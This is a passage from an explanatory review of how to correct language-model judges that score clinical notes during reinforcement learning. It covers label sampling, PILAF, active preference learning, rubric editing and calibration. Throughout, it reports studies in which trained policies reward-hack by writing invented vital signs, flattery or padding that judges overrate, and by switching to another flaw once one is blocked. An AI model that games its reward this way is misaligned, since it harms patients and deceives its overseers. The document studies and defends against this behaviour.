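| Error after 58 different labels | 36.9% | 21.6% | 19.4% |
| Average draws needed to collect all 116 labels | more than 14,000 | 1,055 | 450 |

A simple calculation nearly reproduces the second row. With 256 draws over 58 questions, the sampler visits each question about 4.4 times. The chance that it never draws the wrong answer to a given question is 87% for the base model (0.969^4.4), 12% for the judge-optimised model and 5% for the envelope. If the error stays at 37.7% on questions whose wrong answer has no label and falls to nearly zero on the others, the average errors should be about 33%, 4.7% and 1.8%.

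The experiment therefore confirms the theory's account of how often each source finds the errors, using a real model's probabilities and a real judge's scores. It cannot show how a trained model would behave or how far a correction would spread to unlabelled answers.

The number of draws also exaggerates the difference in how much labelling is needed, because an answer that is drawn again doesn't need a new label. Counting each labelled answer only once, the envelope's lead over the judge-optimised model is about two percentage points after 58 labels. With a smaller judge, Qwen3.5 9B, the judge-optimised model is slightly ahead, with an error of 21.5% compared with 21.9%. Since each question has only two possible answers, a developer could also label both, which would take 116 labels and no sampling, but labelling every possible output isn't feasible for clinical notes.

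Judge-optimised samples had one weakness with the smaller judge. After 256 draws, the errors were 37.0% for the base model, 3.3% for the judge-optimised model and 2.3% for the envelope. But collecting all 116 labels took at least 3,960 draws from the judge-optimised model, compared with 450 from the envelope. Presumably the judge-optimised model gives the same answer to a few of the questions almost every time, so the other answer rarely comes up.

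Partial correction made the judge worse when the researchers changed the user's message to deny the correct answer instead of suggesting a wrong one. The uncorrected judge's error in this case was only 3.4%. Correcting it with base-model labels raised the error to 4.6%, while envelope labels lowered it to 2.4%.

### Errors of different sizes

The simulations are the only experiments in which the envelope clearly beats judge-optimised samples. They use the example of four rare bad outputs, which the judge overrates either equally or by different amounts. When the amounts differ, the judge-optimised model writes the most overrated output almost every time.

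Dandapanthula and colleagues varied the number of labels from 8 to 64 and the number of possible outputs from 5 to 17. Without any labels, the loss at β = 2 was about 4.0.

| Source of 64 labels | Loss with unequal errors |
|---|---|
| Base model | 3.96 with five possible outputs |
| Judge-optimised model | Above 3.4 for every number of outputs |
| Half from each | Little better than the judge-optimised model |
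| Envelope | Below 0.2 for every number of outputs |

The judge-optimised labels corrected one bad output, and the policy then moved to the next one. The envelope labels covered all four bad outputs, although some of the labels went to harmless outputs. With 17 outputs and equal errors, 16 envelope labels were no better than base-model labels.

Real training runs offer some independent support for the worry that correcting only the most obvious error can leave the model another one to exploit. In four of their runs with planted flaws, Lyu and colleagues blocked one kind of flaw with a rule, as a developer might after discovering it. In three of these, the model then exploited the flaw they had predicted would come next. In three of four other runs, with two planted flaws, the model exploited one first and then switched to the other, which the judge accepted more often.

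Envelope sampling is less certain to solve this for a language model. In the simulations, the researchers drew directly from the exact envelope, which nobody can yet do for long texts. In the clinical experiment, the sampler kept most of its proposals, so its samples stayed close to the judge-optimised model's output, with little of the reweighting that succeeds in the simulations.

In the simulations, each label also corrects only one output. If a single note prompts the editor to write a rule against every kind of invented finding, judge-optimised samples could help correct errors that they do not contain. Testing this would require a language-model task with several unrelated errors that the judge overrates by different amounts. Dandapanthula and colleagues have not run such a test.

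### A model in place of the physicians

GPT-5.6 Terra supplied both the labels and the final grades in the main clinical experiment, so any blind spot it has affects both. Its counts of invented vital signs are probably its most reliable output. In *Marking the Wrong Symptoms* (2026), a study of medical texts, a language-model judge and a physician agreed well on the number of fabricated entities (kappa 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement).

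The quality ratings are less certain, because the models trained after envelope labels wrote shorter notes. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, built pairs of clinical notes that differed by one error. Across eight designs of language-model judge, the judge scored the flawed note lower in 79–94% of pairs when the error was added or altered content, but in only 50–63% when it was a missing fact. Guessing would give 50%. The reference model's ratings might therefore reward a shorter note for containing fewer invented facts without penalising it for omissions. The original completeness judge did score the envelope arm's notes slightly lower than the base-model arm's (0.852 compared with 0.875), but the difference is within the noise.

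Dandapanthula and colleagues avoided a common source of error by grading notes against the transcripts. ACI-Bench also contains notes written by clinicians, but Fox and colleagues audited 45 of them and found a material discrepancy with the transcript in every one.

Physicians might also give less weight than the reference model does to the difference of one unsupported claim per note between judge-optimised and envelope labels. *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) points out that clinicians readily accept inferences and paraphrases that a judge with strict instructions about evidence may reject.

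Another study gives reason to check the results with real clinicians. Pakull, Warmer and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-paradigm audit of large language model judges for clinical text evaluation*, compared six judges with expert panels on German hospital documents. Replacing the experts with the judges changed 57.2% of the ratings, and the judges missed 10.2% of clinical errors. The judges were open-weight models working in German, so these rates may not apply to GPT-5.6 Terra.

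Training with a better rubric can also leave faults uncorrected if the rubric does not mention them. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a medical training run in which frontier models preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the untrained model on 78.4% when they judged without it. The clinical-note experiment partly guards against this problem because its overall quality rating does not depend on the completeness rubric. That rating did not fall after training with envelope labels.

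Five of the study's six authors list an affiliation with Abridge, a clinical-documentation company, and the two lead authors did the work as interns there. Abridge uses language-model judges to evaluate its own systems, so it has a commercial interest in methods for correcting them. It also collects ratings and edits from clinicians, which could make it easier to arrange a test with real physicians' labels. The researchers have published their code and prompts, but no independent replication or critique had appeared by early December 2026.

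### How rare an error has to be

Both language-model tasks favour judge-optimised samples from the start, because the judge overrates something the base model seldom does. The size of the advantage also depends on the label budget, and the clinical experiment tried only eight notes. If 1.6% of base-model notes are severe fabrications, 100 labels have an 80% chance of including one, and 200 have a 96% chance. Far fewer labels are needed to include a common error. Palm and colleagues (2025) report that reviewers found hallucinations in 31% of notes drafted by AI from recorded consultations. At that rate, eight base-model notes would include at least one with a hallucination 95% of the time. The editor would still have to respond properly to the hallucination, as the experiment with the earlier models shows.

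At the other extreme, an error can be too rare for the model to encounter during training. Lyu and colleagues multiplied how often the starting model produced each flaw by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 of their main runs with reward hacking, the model first exploited the flaw with the highest product. The flaw that the judge accepted most often was the first exploited in only six of those runs.

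In those runs, the models did not learn to exploit any flaw that began with fewer than about 1.9 rewarded answers per step out of 256, or about 0.75%. When nothing was planted, only 19 of 174,760 answers had flaws of these kinds, and the models did not learn to exploit them within 300 steps.

An error that appears in 0.75% of base-model outputs has a 90% chance of appearing at least once among 300 labelled outputs. For training runs like these, a few hundred base-model labels would probably reveal the first error the policy will exploit. Judge-optimised samples would reveal it with far fewer labels, but would require a preliminary training run. The threshold will vary, since flaws with lower products took longer to spread, and a longer run might reach rarer ones.

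For the hospital, which can afford only a handful of physician reviews, the experiments support reviewing notes from a judge-optimised copy of its model rather than a random sample of its current notes. They give little reason to add the envelope's reweighting. They did not include the cheaper option of having physicians review the base-model notes that the judge ranked highest. This would have needed no preliminary training run, because the judge in the clinical procedure only ranked a fixed pool of those notes.

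## Choosing responses within a source, and using other models' outputs

Reviewing the notes that the judge ranks highest is one way to choose among the outputs of a single model. Most research on such choices concerns reward models trained on comparisons. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that a labeller shown answers a and b to the same prompt prefers a with probability

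σ(h(a) − h(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Training then looks for the reward model r that makes the observed choices most likely when r replaces h. The resulting model depends on which pairs the labeller sees.

### The best of N answers

The simplest method is to show the labeller two random answers from the same model. A common alternative is to draw N answers, have the labeller pick the best, and pair it with either the worst answer or a random one of the rest. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) works out what a reward model learns from such pairs.

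Their exact result covers a simplified case, in which the rejected answer is a fresh random draw. Let F(x) be the share of the model's answers that are no better than x. If no single answer is very probable, the result reduces to

r(x) = (N − 1)·log F(x) + a constant.

This reward ranks all answers correctly, but it measures an answer's rank among the model's outputs rather than its quality. The reward gap between an answer at the 90th percentile and the median answer is 0.59 when N = 2 and 8.8 when N = 16. Wider gaps are easier to learn from a few pairs because only a larger estimation error can reverse them. They also make training more aggressive. Unless the developer rescales the rewards, raising N from 2 to 16 has the same effect as multiplying the optimisation pressure β by 15.

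The drawback of a large N is that nearly every pair includes one of the very best answers, so the data contain few comparisons between middling ones. In a simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, a larger N gave better accuracy when pairs were scarce. With about 8,000 pairs or more, N = 2 did as well or better, and with 131,072 pairs it beat N = 8 by up to ten percentage points.

They also tested answers by Llama 3.1 8B, with a strong reward model as the labeller. There, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2. But if the labeller compares two answers at a time, the smaller set takes nearly four times as many comparisons. Finding the best of 16 answers takes 15 comparisons, since each one eliminates a single answer, so 2,048 pairs would require 30,720. (The paper gives log₂ N, or 4, which is the number of rounds in a knockout tournament.) The method saves work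 only if the labeller can take in many answers at a glance, which is possible with images but not for a physician reading 16 clinical notes.

The formula for r also implies that two answers are easier to tell apart if many of the model's other answers fall between them in quality. Pukdee and colleagues tested this by changing the mix of answers before forming the pairs. On a safety dataset, adding low-scoring answers made the reward model better at telling harmful answers from acceptable ones, and adding high-scoring answers made it worse. Filtering out mediocre outputs before labelling could therefore be a mistake.

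### PILAF

In *PILAF*, Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2025) chose pairs of responses so that fitting the reward model would also push the policy towards its true objective, the reference score minus the KL penalty. Their method applies once the current policy μ has moved away from the base model π. They used it with DPO, in which the policy also serves as the reward model. Its implied reward for an output x is (1/β)·log[μ(x)/π(x)], which is higher for outputs that training has made more likely.

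For each prompt, the sampling rule is:

1. With probability one half, draw both answers from μ.
2. Otherwise, draw one answer from μ₊ and the other from μ₋, where μ₊(x) is proportional to μ(x)·[μ(x)/π(x)]^(1/β) and μ₋(x) is proportional to μ(x)·[π(x)/μ(x)]^(1/β).
3. Ask the labeller which answer is better, and update the policy on the result.

If μ is the ideal policy for some reward at pressure β, then μ₊ and μ₋ are the ideal policies for the same reward at β + 1 and β − 1. Feng and colleagues used a penalty weight of 0.1, which means a β of 10, so their extra pairs came from slightly more and slightly less optimised versions of the policy. Sampling from these versions requires no further training, because the sampler combines the scores from μ and π for the possible next tokens at each step.

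The shape of σ explains the rule. Suppose the true reward gap is 4 for one pair and 1 for another, and the policy implies gaps of 2 and −1. The policy's gap is wrong by 2 in both cases, and the two errors matter equally to the true objective if the pairs are equally common. But fitting compares probabilities, which are 0.98 (true) and 0.88 (implied) for the first pair, and 0.73 and 0.27 for the second. With ordinary sampling, the first error therefore has less than a quarter of the influence of the second.

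More generally, fitting multiplies a small error in an implied gap g by 1/(2 + eᵍ + e⁻ᵍ). The sampling rule makes a pair more frequent in proportion to 2 + eᵍ + e⁻ᵍ, so the two factors cancel. The cancellation is exact for a version of the rule with normalising constants, which the practical rule leaves out. The policy then moves in nearly the same direction as it would under the true objective. The remaining mismatch grows with the square of the error in the gap, so the argument is weakest when the policy's implied rewards are badly wrong.

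Feng and colleagues tested the rule on Llama 3.1 8B, using a reward model instead of human labellers. The table shows results from a second round of DPO, in which every method started from the same policy.

| How the pair is chosen | Average reward | KL from the starting model | Reward minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two random answers | −10.16 | 35.20 | −13.68 |
| Best and worst of eight, by the policy's implied reward | −10.13 | 32.38 | −13.37 |
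| One answer from the policy, one from the starting model | −10.51 | 22.86 | −12.80 |
| PILAF | −9.80 | 25.01 | −12.30 |

PILAF matched the other methods' final rewards about halfway through training, which Feng and colleagues count as saving over 40% of labelling and computing. Each PILAF pair takes about 1.5 times as much computation to generate as an ordinary pair. In this experiment the labeller judged all the pairs before the round began, so a developer would save labels only by deciding in advance to buy fewer. When the labeller instead judged new pairs at every step, PILAF reached about the same reward as random pairs (−4.88 against −4.96) with less drift (a KL of 15.4 against 21.5).

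These savings come from a dataset with 161,000 training prompts, so they may not carry over to a budget of a few hundred labels. PILAF also cannot help with labels bought before any training. At that point μ and π are the same model, so μ₊ and μ₋ are identical to it and the rule reduces to drawing two random answers. The hospital could apply the rule to its judge-optimised copy, but nobody has tested that.

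### Choosing the pairs the model is unsure about

Active learning starts with a pool of unlabelled pairs and uses the labels collected so far to decide which pair to label next. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, assume that the reward gap in each pair is a weighted sum of known features, such as the difference between the two answers' embeddings. After each batch of labels, they estimate every gap and its margin of error. They then choose the pair with the largest "remaining uncertainty",

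margin of error − |estimated gap|.

If this number is positive, the confidence interval must shrink by that amount before it excludes zero and we can tell which answer is better.

| Pair | Estimated gap | Margin of error | Remaining uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Zhao and Jun's criterion chooses pair B. A method that picks the widest interval would choose A, although the model's estimates already show which answer in that pair is better. A method that picks the smallest gap would choose C, although there is little left to learn about that pair.

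They prove that their criterion can save many labels. In an example with d unrelated pairs, one of them a near tie with a gap of ε, choosing the widest interval takes on the order of d/ε² labels, while their criterion takes on the order of d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

Their main experiment used human preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness collected by Anthropic, and trained only a linear layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter model. They compared their criterion with five others:

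- choosing pairs at random;
- choosing the smallest estimated gap;
- choosing the widest interval;
- D-optimal design, which reduces the overall uncertainty about the feature weights;
- selective sampling, which goes through the pairs in random order and takes the first whose lower confidence bound falls below a threshold.

Averaged over 50 runs, Zhao and Jun's criterion gave the most accurate reward model. D-optimal design did well early on but improved slowly after that, while choosing the smallest gap started slowly and nearly caught up. The reward models trained using their criterion also picked better answers from sets of eight, as scored by two larger reward models, although some of the confidence intervals included no difference. Zhao and Jun did not train a policy, and they leave open how much a more accurate reward model would improve one.

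The criterion gives low priority to pairs that the reward model gets confidently wrong, which matters for reward hacking. Suppose the reward model scores a note with invented vital signs 1.0 higher than an honest one, with a margin of error of 0.2 on the difference. The remaining uncertainty is 0.2 − 1.0 = −0.8, so the physicians would see this pair only after every more doubtful one. Zhao and Jun's guarantee rules this case out by assuming that the features can express the true reward. If no feature reflects whether the transcript supports a reading, the interval can be narrow and still exclude the true difference. A prompted judge may not have a valid margin of error.

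PILAF has less of this problem because it shows labellers more of the pairs with large implied gaps. A developer who uses active selection can compensate by setting aside some labels for randomly chosen outputs and some for the outputs the judge scores highest.

### Pairs from a stronger model

Outputs from a stronger model are easy to obtain and often better than anything the policy writes. In *Chasing the Tail*, Zhang and colleagues tested whether such outputs make good training data for a reward model. The policy, which started as Qwen3 8B Base, answered medical questions. For each of 5,000 questions, they drew two answers from the base model or two from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1 chose the better one. They trained a reward model on the base model's pairs, Gemini's pairs, or both, and then trained the policy against it.

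GPT-4.1 also compared each trained policy's answers with those of Qwen3 8B, a stronger version of the policy. The last column gives the score on HealthBench, a benchmark that grades medical answers against criteria curated by experts.

| Source of the pairs | Number of pairs | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5,000 | 26.8% | 0.304 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5,000 | 22.4% | 0.280 |
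| Both | 10,000 | 30.7% | 0.303 |

Gemini's pairs alone gave the worst result on both measures. Adding them to the base model's pairs raised the win rate but left the HealthBench score unchanged. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the extra pairs taught the reward model superficial features that a language-model judge prefers but that do not improve the answers. The same judge had labelled the pairs, which makes this explanation more plausible.

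Gemini's answers may not have caused the gain, because the combined set also had twice as many pairs. A reward model trained on 10,000 base-model pairs might have improved just as much. The gain is also uncertain, because with 1,000 test questions a difference of 3.9 points is only about twice its standard error. Zhang and colleagues note that other teams have trained good reward models on other models' outputs, using up to 20 million examples.

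They found a better use for strong outputs, which was to write a rubric for each question:

1. GPT-4.1 drafts a list of yes-or-no criteria with weights from 1 to 3.
2. A smaller model scores a pool of strong answers against the list.
3. GPT-4.1 compares the two highest-scoring answers and revises the list to separate them.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat with the new list.

For one question, about a girl with a dangerous blood clot behind the eye, two Gemini answers tied at 18 out of 20. The revised rubric added criteria such as recommending an urgent scan to confirm the diagnosis, which only one answer did. The scores became 25 and 22 out of 27. A policy can meet such a criterion without copying Gemini's style, so the revised rubric is less likely to reward superficial resemblance.

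| Rubric | Win rate | HealthBench |
|---|---|---|
| First draft | 21.7% | 0.300 |
| Revised with one pair from a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 22.4% | 0.291 |
| Revised with one pair from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 26.5% | 0.316 |
| Revised with four pairs from Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.4% | 0.335 |
| Revised with four pairs from a pool of 16 strong models | 34.4% | 0.351 |

Here the HealthBench score rose along with the win rate. In longer runs, policies trained on the first-draft rubric soon got worse, while those trained on the most refined rubric kept their gains for much longer. Even the most refined rubrics agreed with GPT-4.1 on only 48% of pairs of answers by Qwen3 8B, compared with 40% for the first drafts, counting ties as disagreements.

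This method trains a judge to tell excellent answers from good ones, but the hospital's problem is that its judge rates bad notes as excellent. Strong models' notes may contain few invented vital signs, so the physicians could read any number of them and still not discover the judge's error.

### Accuracy on the policy's own outputs

Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, point out that a reward model scores only what the policy writes during policy training, so its accuracy on a benchmark of other models' answers can be misleading. They demonstrated this by training five reward models for the same policy, Pythia 2.8B, on the same number of prompts. They varied the share of prompts whose response pairs came from the policy before its training. The other pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of other models' answers.

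| Share of prompts with the policy's own pairs | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 58.7% | 76.2% |

A developer who chose by accuracy on UltraFeedback would pick the last reward model, which is the worst on the policy's own outputs. Razin and colleagues found that reward models of this kind trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking. This experiment also compares sources more cleanly than the one with Gemini, because the number of prompts is fixed. Replacing a quarter of the policy's own pairs made almost no difference, while replacing all of them led to a drop of seven points.

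The paper's main result is that training is slow when a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the outputs the policy usually writes, even if it ranks them perfectly. When the researchers squeezed the true reward's scores together without changing their order, the policy improved more slowly than it did with less accurate reward models.

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a reward model's origins matter too. They used 17 reward models to train Tulu 3 8B SFT, which started with an average score of 54.1 over nine tasks. Reward models built from the Tulu family and trained on similar prompts raised that average to about 60, whether their benchmark scores were mediocre or good. Results were much worse when the reward model came from a different lineage, such as Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, or had been trained on different prompts. Some of the reward models with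 the highest benchmark scores barely improved the policy. Lineage has a narrow meaning here, since Tulu 3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct descend from the same base model.

The benchmark was much more useful for predicting how well a reward model would pick the best of 16 finished answers, with a correlation of 0.87 across 113 reward models. Malik and colleagues recommend training one's own model with the recipe of a high-scoring reward model, instead of using the published reward model directly.

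This finding concerns the reward model's starting weights and training prompts, so it is only indirect evidence about which outputs to label. A mismatch is also not always harmful. FuturixAI's judge stayed accurate during training even though its calibration was fitted to other models' answers. Labelled outputs from other models are a reasonable supplement, but the developer should test the resulting calibration on the policy's own outputs.

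### Dividing 200 labels

Suppose the hospital has a budget for 200 physician reviews, each scoring one note from 0 to 1. No study has compared ways of dividing such a budget, but the following split is reasonable.

| Purpose | Notes to review | Labels |
|---|---|---|
| Finding errors | Random notes from the judge-optimised model | 60 |
| Finding errors | Base-model notes that the judge scores highest | 20 |
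| Fitting the correction | Random notes, half from each of these two models | 60 |
| Held-out check | Random notes from a copy trained against the recalibrated judge | 60 |

With 60 random notes from the judge-optimised model, the physicians have a 95% chance of seeing any kind of error that affects at least 5% of its notes. The 20 high-scoring base-model notes are a precaution in case the preliminary training run missed something. Both groups should include notes the judge is confident about.

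The correction needs fresh notes for two reasons. If someone has rewritten the rubric in response to the first 80 notes, the new judge will look better on those than on others. The 20 high-scoring notes are also not a random sample, so including them could make the correction lower high scores too much. The 30 base-model notes protect against the judge underrating the kind of good notes the hospital's model usually writes.

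The hospital saves the last 60 reviews until it has trained a trial copy of its model against the recalibrated judge. If the differences between the judge's and the physicians' scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, this check has an 80% chance of detecting an average bias of 0.09. It can also reveal errors that the correction missed. In the clinical experiment, the rate of severe fabrications was 15.1% after training with base-model labels, and at that rate 60 notes would contain about nine. If the physicians find none, the hospital can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 5%, but 5% is still about three times the untrained model's rate of 1.6%.

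If the check reveals a problem, the hospital can use those 60 reviews to improve the correction. It will then need new reviews to check the improved version.

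## Turning labels into a correction of the judge

Once the physicians' labels have shown where the judge is wrong, the hospital has to correct the judge's scores. The options range from subtracting a single number from every score to retraining the whole judge. The simplest ones need few labels, but they cannot correct the kind of error that training exploits.

### Adding a constant

Suppose the judge scores notes 0.1 too high on average, so the hospital subtracts 0.1 from every score. For any constant c, the exponential formula gives

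π(x)·exp(β(j(x) + c)) / Σ π(y)·exp(β(j(y) + c)) = π(x)·exp(βj(x)) / Σ π(y)·exp(βj(y)),

because exp(βc) multiplies the numerator and every term of the sum, and so cancels. At β = 20 and c = −0.1, each weight shrinks to 13.5% of its former size, but so does the total. The trained policy stays exactly the same.

The sum covers the outputs for one prompt, so the constant can differ between prompts. If the judge scores notes from paediatric consultations too generously, subtracting 0.2 from all of those scores will make the hospital's reports more accurate, but it won't affect what the model learns to write.

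### Fits that preserve the ranking

Platt scaling replaces the judge's score j with r = σ(a·j + b), where σ is the logistic function and a and b are fitted to the labels. Wang's correction was of this type. If a is positive, r always rises with j, so the ranking of answers stays the same, and best-of-N selection picks the same answer before and after the fit. The fit changes only the gaps between scores, and therefore how strongly training favours higher-scoring answers.

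Some training methods barely use the gaps between the judge's scores. In their clinical experiment, Dandapanthula and colleagues used the judge only to rank notes into pairs. An increasing fit would have produced the same 32 pairs, and so the same trained model, as long as it kept the gaps above 0.01, the threshold for a clear preference.

Isotonic regression is more flexible because it fits any curve that never falls. It can give two answers the same score but cannot reverse their order. *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) uses it to correct judges that consistently score higher or lower than people do, which is sensible because the aim there is evaluation.

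### An example with four notes

Suppose the hospital's model can write four notes for a consultation. Note D contains invented vital signs, and the judge likes it best.

| Note | Base-model probability | Judge's score | Physicians' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| B | 30% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| C | 17% | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| D (invented vital signs) | 3% | 0.95 | 0.10 |

The next table compares four corrections, each fitted to a large sample of base-model notes, with the uncorrected judge and the physicians' scores. It shows results for the ideal trained policy at β = 20. The base model's average physician score is 0.57.

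| Reward used for training | Scores for A, B, C, D | Average score before training | Share of note D after training | Physicians' average after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | 0.60, 0.70, 0.80, 0.95 | 0.67 | 73% | 0.27 |
| Constant subtracted | 0.49, 0.59, 0.69, 0.84 | 0.57 | 73% | 0.27 |
| Logistic fit | 0.53, 0.58, 0.63, 0.70 | 0.57 | 25% | 0.53 |
| Isotonic fit | 0.50, 0.60, 0.70, 0.70 | 0.57 | 12% | 0.67 |
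| Logistic fit with a term for invented vital signs | 0.49, 0.64, 0.77, 0.10 | 0.57 | below 0.01% | 0.77 |
| Physicians' score | 0.50, 0.60, 0.80, 0.10 | 0.57 | below 0.01% | 0.79 |

Every correction makes the average score before training exactly right, so all would pass a mean-residual test on the base model. But they affect training very differently.

The logistic fit helps only because it roughly halves the gaps between scores, which is much like halving β. If the hospital raised β to about 44, note D would again make up 73% of the output. If it instead drew 16 notes from the base model and kept the highest-scoring one, it would choose note D 39% of the time, with or without the fit.

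Even the benefit at β = 20 may disappear in practice. Some versions of GRPO, including Wang's, divide rewards by their standard deviation within each group, which cancels any uniform scaling. In a group with one copy of each note, note D would score 1.45 standard deviations above the average with the uncorrected judge and 1.43 with the logistic fit.

The isotonic fit does better because it gives notes C and D the same value. Training then cannot favour D over C, so D's share of the two notes can never exceed the 15% it has under the base model. But a fit to the score alone can do no more than tie the notes unless it reverses the ranking.

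If the hospital fitted the logistic curve to notes from its judge-optimised model, 73% of those notes would be note D. High scores would then mostly go with bad notes, so the coefficient a would be negative, and training would favour note A, the worst of the three honest notes. The labels that best reveal an error can therefore do harm if the correction uses only the score.

### Adding features to the fit

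The fit with an extra term works because it can lower note D's score without lowering the others. It also makes better use of the judge. In the plain logistic fit, the bad notes with high scores make every high score look less reliable, so the coefficient a is 2.0. With the extra term, a rises to 6.2, so training favours note C over notes A and B much more strongly.

A feature can change the ranking only if it varies between answers to the same prompt. Length does, so a length term can correct a judge that overrates long notes. All notes for the same consultation share its topic, so a topic term can improve the hospital's reports but can't change which note scores highest. To do that, it must be combined with another feature, for example by penalising length more heavily in paediatric notes.

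The feature must also be easy to measure on every output during training. A short program could check whether each number in the vital-signs section appears in the transcript. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) recommends such deterministic checks where possible and suggests showing the judge only the context needed for each criterion.

Estimating the size of the penalty requires labelled examples of the fault. If the differences between the physicians' scores and the fitted scores have a standard deviation of 0.25, ten faulty notes are enough to estimate the penalty to within about 0.15 either way. At a base rate of 3%, the hospital would have to label over 300 random notes from the base model to find ten faulty ones, compared with about 14 notes from the judge-optimised model in this example.

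The main weakness of such fits is that someone has to think of each feature. A penalty for invented vital signs does not cover invented examination findings. A fit can also penalise a feature that is only correlated with the real fault. If the long notes in the sample are worse because they contain invented details, a fit with only a length term will penalise length, and the policy may learn to leave out things the patient said.

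### How far one label reaches

Overwriting the judge's score on each labelled output requires no choice of features, but it leaves the scores of all other outputs uncorrected. The trivia task of Dandapanthula and colleagues gives some idea of how much this matters. In their main analysis, each label corrected an answer's score in every version of the question, regardless of the order of the options or how the user had stated a belief. With 64 envelope draws, this reduced the error rate from 37.7% to 20.3%. When each label corrected only the version drawn, the error rate after 64 draws was 27.7%.

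A new rule in the judge's rubric can correct its judgements in many more cases. One note with an invented blood pressure could lead to a rule against any measurement that the transcript does not support, and the judge would then apply that rule to every future note. Zhang and colleagues argue in *Chasing the Tail* that rubrics can encode general principles from limited data, whereas reward models trained on comparisons need far more data.

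The examples given to the editor affect the rules it writes. When Zhang and colleagues sorted the changes to their medical rubrics by type, pairs from the weaker of two Gemini models accounted for 56.5% of new penalties and prohibitions and 67.2% of corrected errors. Pairs from the stronger model more often led the editor to split complex criteria into parts. The differences are modest, but they suggest that a hospital worried about invented findings should give its editor notes that contain some.

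A rule can also penalise correct wording. A ban on unsupported findings might lead the judge to mark down "afebrile" when the doctor said the patient had no fever. Before adopting an edit, the hospital can use both the old and the new rubric to score 20 or 30 notes that the physicians liked, and read any whose score drops sharply.

Dandapanthula and colleagues also guarded against overreach by instructing their editor to cite specific labelled notes for every change, check each criticism against the transcript and ignore any that turned out to be false. These requirements make an edit easier to audit, but they do not guarantee that its penalties are large enough, as the two clinical rubrics showed.

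The hospital could instead add the labelled notes to the judge's prompt as examples. This avoids writing a rule, but the judge then has to infer one, and nobody can read that inferred rule to check it for loopholes.

### Rubrics that training still exploits

A better rubric does not eliminate reward hacking. Liu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter judge a separate rubric for each instruction, written by the model that supplied the reference labels. The rubrics raised the judge's agreement with that model from 0.42 to 0.61 before fine-tuning, and from 0.88 to 0.90 after it, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Policies trained against the fine-tuned judge showed much the same reward hacking with the rubrics as without them.

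*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates two causes. The judge may misapply the rubric, or the rubric may leave out something important.

To measure the first, the researchers trained a model with 7 billion parameters on medical and scientific questions. Every 25 steps, they calculated the share of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three models on a stronger panel rejected. With GPT-4o mini as the judge, that share rose from 39% to 65% on the medical questions. With the more accurate GPT-OSS 120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

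The errors fell into three groups of similar size. The judges credited multi-part criteria when the answer met only some of the parts, credited claims the answer never made, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The proportions were nearly the same for both judges, although the weaker one made about seven times as many errors. Splitting multi-part criteria into single requirements should reduce errors of the first kind.

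Using a better judge does not fix the second cause. In a sample of the rubrics, 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for containing something, and only 8.6% depended on checking that its content was correct or avoided a fault. After a policy was trained on medical questions with the stronger judge, frontier models grading without the rubric rated its answers 1.07 points higher for completeness on a seven-point scale, but 0.85 lower for factual correctness and 2.91 lower for conciseness. The hospital's completeness rubric has the same bias, since all nine of its elements reward a note for including something.

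The size of a penalty matters as well as its presence. If a note gains the full two points each for invented vital signs, examination findings and test results, a rule that covers only vital signs removes two of the six points, and the note still gains four points for invented content.

Some exploits have little to do with the content of an answer. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists flattery, self-praise and padding as examples. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy a criterion such as "well-organized" by opening every answer with a tidy bulleted summary. Its remedy is to omit a random part of the rubric at each training step, so that no fixed template earns a high score every time. This makes exploitation harder but does not add criteria missing from the original rubric.

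In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang and colleagues compared judging each rubric criterion in a separate call with judging them all in one call. Using one call reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings and made a judge with 3 billion parameters more lenient. A hospital with a small judge could therefore check its most important new rule in a separate call.

### Retraining the judge

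Retraining is the most flexible option because a reward model with new weights can in principle learn any pattern in the labels, including ones that nobody could state as a rule. But retraining takes thousands of comparisons, as Gao and colleagues found in their experiments, and the hospital can collect far fewer.

Starting from an existing reward model reduces the number of labels needed, but a few hundred new labels can still shift previously correct scores, with no written rule to show what changed. A large dataset doesn't guarantee safety either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, policies exploited a fine-tuned judge that had been trained on about 164,000 labelled examples.

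With 200 labels, the best choice is probably an edited rubric with a programmed check for the worst known fault. The hospital can add a logistic fit if it wants to report accurate averages.

### How far to trust the labels

All of these corrections treat the reference labels as the truth. Random mistakes in the labels do limited harm. Suppose each label says whether a note is acceptable, and is wrong with probability e whatever the note. If a share q of some group of notes is acceptable, the labels will suggest a share of

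e + (1 − 2e)·q.

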